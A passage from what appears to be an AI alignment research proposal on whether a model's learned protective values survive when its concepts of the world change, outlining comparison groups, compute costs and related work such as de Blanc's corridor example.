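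If the values persist, the two halves should part ways. Models that learned to protect what can be hurt should start protecting rock animals unprompted, while models that learned that movement is sacred should go on guarding seed cases. Saved copies from every few steps would reveal any gap. Several comparison groups would help to separate the explanations:

- Models that read the new natural history but nothing about wardens would show how much protection comes from the kindness in ordinary pretraining text.
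- Models that read an equal amount of new facts that leave the old division intact would show how much the value fades through forgetting.
- Models that receive a few fresh lessons after the change would show whether a lost value is easy to relearn.
- Models that a fixed scoring program keeps rewarding for avoiding harm would show whether a constant signal can rebuild the value.

An ordinary model already knows about corals, so the new natural history would only be a new use of familiar concepts. A stricter experiment would train models from scratch on text that leaves out the relevant idea, then introduce it later. Tice and colleagues showed that large-scale filtering is possible by removing more than 9 per cent of their pretraining text to keep out discussion of AI. But each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, and a reliable answer would need many runs. Even if the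 value survived in every run, it would take 59 runs to be 95 per cent confident that it fails to survive less than one time in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). Smaller models would need less computing, but the results would be weaker evidence about large ones.

A search found no experiment of this kind, though one may exist under another description. The closest was *JEPA-TTT* (2026), which is about agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. The researchers change how the surroundings respond to the agent's actions and let the agent update its model, but they keep the same possible states, the same way of observing them, and the same score for success. In de Blanc's corridor example, this would mean learning new rules for moving through the same corridor, so the concepts that define the agent's goal would still apply.
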